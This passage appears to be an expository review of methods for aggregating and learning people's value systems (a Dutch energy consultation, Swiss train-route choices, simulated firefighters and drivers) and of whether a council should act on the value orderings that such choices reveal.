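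u = − the sum of ((ω_j − ω_ij) ÷ (1 − ω_ij))² over all values j

where ω_ij is the weight person i gives value j and ω_j is the group's weight. The division makes people less willing to compromise on values they care about. It also gives much more influence to people with lopsided weights. If all three residents formed one group, the one at 0.9 would count eleven times as much as either neighbour at 0.4, and the agreement would be 0.82. The average was 0.57 and the median 0.40.

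Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the procedure to 876 participants in the Dutch consultation. They set everyone's tolerance from the distances between pairs of participants:

| Tolerance | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| First quartile of the distances | 45 |
| Median | 8 |
| Third quartile | 3 |
| Largest distance | 1 |

With the lowest tolerance, one large group formed alongside many small ones, many of which had only one member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues recommend the version with eight groups, which satisfies people nearly as well as the version with 45. Making the municipality a major energy supplier was the favourite option of one group and the least favourite of another.

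They also report much higher satisfaction than under the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Part of this gain is automatic because splitting people into smaller and more similar groups always brings them closer to their group's view. Putting each of the 876 people in their own group would satisfy everyone perfectly. The comparison also uses the new method's own formula for satisfaction, which the older method was not designed to maximise.

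In the European data, countries with lopsided weights have a large influence on what their group agrees. With the median tolerance, the countries split into a mainly eastern group, which includes Italy and Portugal and leans towards religiosity, and a mainly western group, which leans towards permissiveness. When a group settles its view of divorce from the standpoint of religion, each country counts in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − its religious share)², so Georgia counts for 278, Poland for 25 and Italy for 9. The eastern group's agreed rating of divorce is −0.37, which is harsher than the rating of almost every country in the group. In the earlier table of 34 countries, only Georgia and Armenia have a rating that low.

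The tolerances do not guarantee their stated aim, which is that no agreement should be further from a member's original views than that member accepts. At each step, the procedure compares members' current views with one another, not with their original views. Suppose four residents give safety weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and none wants to move by more than 0.25. Each is close enough to the next to form a link, so all four can end up at 0.5, which moves the residents at either end by 0.3.

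The larger difficulty for a council choosing norms is that many rules have to apply to everyone. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different parts of a municipality. This could work for wind turbines if like-minded people live near one another, but not for a register of scooter riders, because they cross the whole town. The council would know which groups disagree, but would still have to choose either Register or Anonymous for everyone.

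### Learning from what people choose

Points and written explanations take effort to collect, so another approach uses ordinary choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* uses data on 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and time between trains. The values assumed to guide these choices are speed, low cost and comfort.

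The method learns a score for each route on each value, which all travellers share, and a small number of value systems, each with its own weights. It gives every traveller the value system that matches most of their choices, adjusts the weights to fit the people assigned to them, and repeats. Two measures judge the result:

- Representativeness is the average share of a traveller's choices that their assigned value system predicts.
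- Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar value systems disagree.

Adding value systems raises representativeness but tends to lower conciseness, because some of the systems become nearly identical. The method looks for the number of systems with the highest ratio of conciseness to (1 − representativeness). A single value system predicted 80.7% of choices, two predicted 81.5% and three 84.5%. Two gave the best ratio, but the researchers used their own judgement and preferred three, because two hardly improved on one.

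| | Comfort group | Speed group | Cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers, on average over ten runs | 262 | 88 | 38 |
| Weight of the main value | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Choices predicted | 86.5% | 79.7% | 81.6% |
| On business trips | 6% | 23% | 3% |
| On shopping trips | 9% | 3% | 16% |
| Average household income | $75,090 | $84,128 | $69,294 |

The groups differ in sensible ways, which is encouraging because the method did not use the travellers' incomes or the purposes of their trips.

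The dominance of comfort is less convincing. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so the model was free to learn which counted as more comfortable. The researchers note that it may therefore have used comfort to explain choices that had other causes. When they fitted only one value system, comfort received almost all the weight. They also trained a network that did not use values, and it matched 96.4% of the choices. They conclude that a weighted sum of three simple values cannot fully explain how people choose.

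In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues extend the method to sequences of actions. They tested it on simulated agents whose value systems they knew. In one simulation, firefighters weigh professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences. The fifteen agents had five value systems between them, and the method found four of these in most runs and predicted 96.8% of preferences. In the other, agents weigh getting a car to its destination against safety and comfort. The 28 agents had fourteen value systems between them. The method described these with four to six value systems and predicted 90.8% of preferences. Sometimes it learned two value systems that were defined differently but led to the same behaviour.

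### Why the same choices can fit different orderings

In another simulation, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learned the values of one agent at a time. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they recovered the weights that firefighters gave to different values almost exactly. The weights of drivers on a map of Shanghai's roads were harder to recover, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel.

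| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Both sets of weights led to the same choices of route. This driver does not care about sustainability, but anyone who trusted the learned weights would think otherwise. The mistake does no harm as long as fast roads save fuel. It would matter if the city proposed a norm that promoted one value at the expense of the other, such as a low speed limit to reduce emissions, and that is when the council would consult the weights. To correct the mistake, the council would need to observe people choosing between speed and sustainability, since more observations of the same kind would not help.

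Learned weights also do not translate directly into the orderings that the norm models use. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver for whom efficiency matters twice as much as sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway. An authority that knew only that this driver ranks efficiency above sustainability, and gave efficiency strict priority as the 2020 method does, would choose the city route instead. The ranking also depends on the units. If we measured efficiency on a scale with numbers ten times as large, its weight would have to fall from 2 to 0.2 to describe the same driver, which would put it below sustainability's weight of 1.

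### Should a council act on the ordering that choices reveal?

Suppose a council overcame these problems and knew how its residents rank their values when they choose. One reason to follow that ranking is that the council would otherwise use its own, or that of the people who come to meetings. A ranking drawn from choices also reflects people who would never answer a survey about abstract values, and it shows what people will give up, which they can easily overstate when asked.

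But choices depend on what people can afford. The Swiss travellers who put cost first had lower incomes than the others, and fewer of them had a car available. They may value comfort as much as anyone but be unable to pay for it. A railway that took their ordering at face value might conclude that poorer passengers don't mind crowded trains, and use that to justify giving them worse service.

Choices also depend on the occasion. A traveller who puts speed first on a business trip may put cost first when going shopping, so the three groups may partly describe kinds of journey rather than kinds of people. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the larger example of people who normally put freedom before safety but reverse the order during a pandemic. An ordering learned from one kind of decision may therefore predict other kinds poorly.

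The most serious objection is that choosing for oneself differs from choosing a rule for everyone. A rider who goes without a helmet because friends do may still vote for a rule that makes everyone wear one. Someone who gives personal details to a scooter company for a discount may want a law against storing them. These choices can be consistent, because a rule, unlike a private choice, also changes what others do. Data on how residents ride would therefore be weak evidence of which scooter norms they want.

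The Dutch consultation avoids part of this problem because it asked people what mattered for the municipality's future decisions, and why, rather than watching how they used energy. A council could also show residents the ranking it has inferred and the norms that would follow, and let them correct it. Residents could then object if the method had put cost-effectiveness first only because the designers had marked it as relevant to every option.

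Letting residents correct an ordering would not make an unjust one just. The poor in Bench-Capon's feudal society might confirm an ordering that places deference above justice because they were raised to. A critic would say that the council must then refuse to act on it, as Bench-Capon and Modgil require when they limit agents to acceptable orderings. A defender of the residents would ask what entitles the council to overrule them. One answer is to exempt a few protections, such as equality before the law, from any ranking and let the residents' ordering decide the rest. The council would have to argue for those protections, because it could not derive them from the residents' choices.
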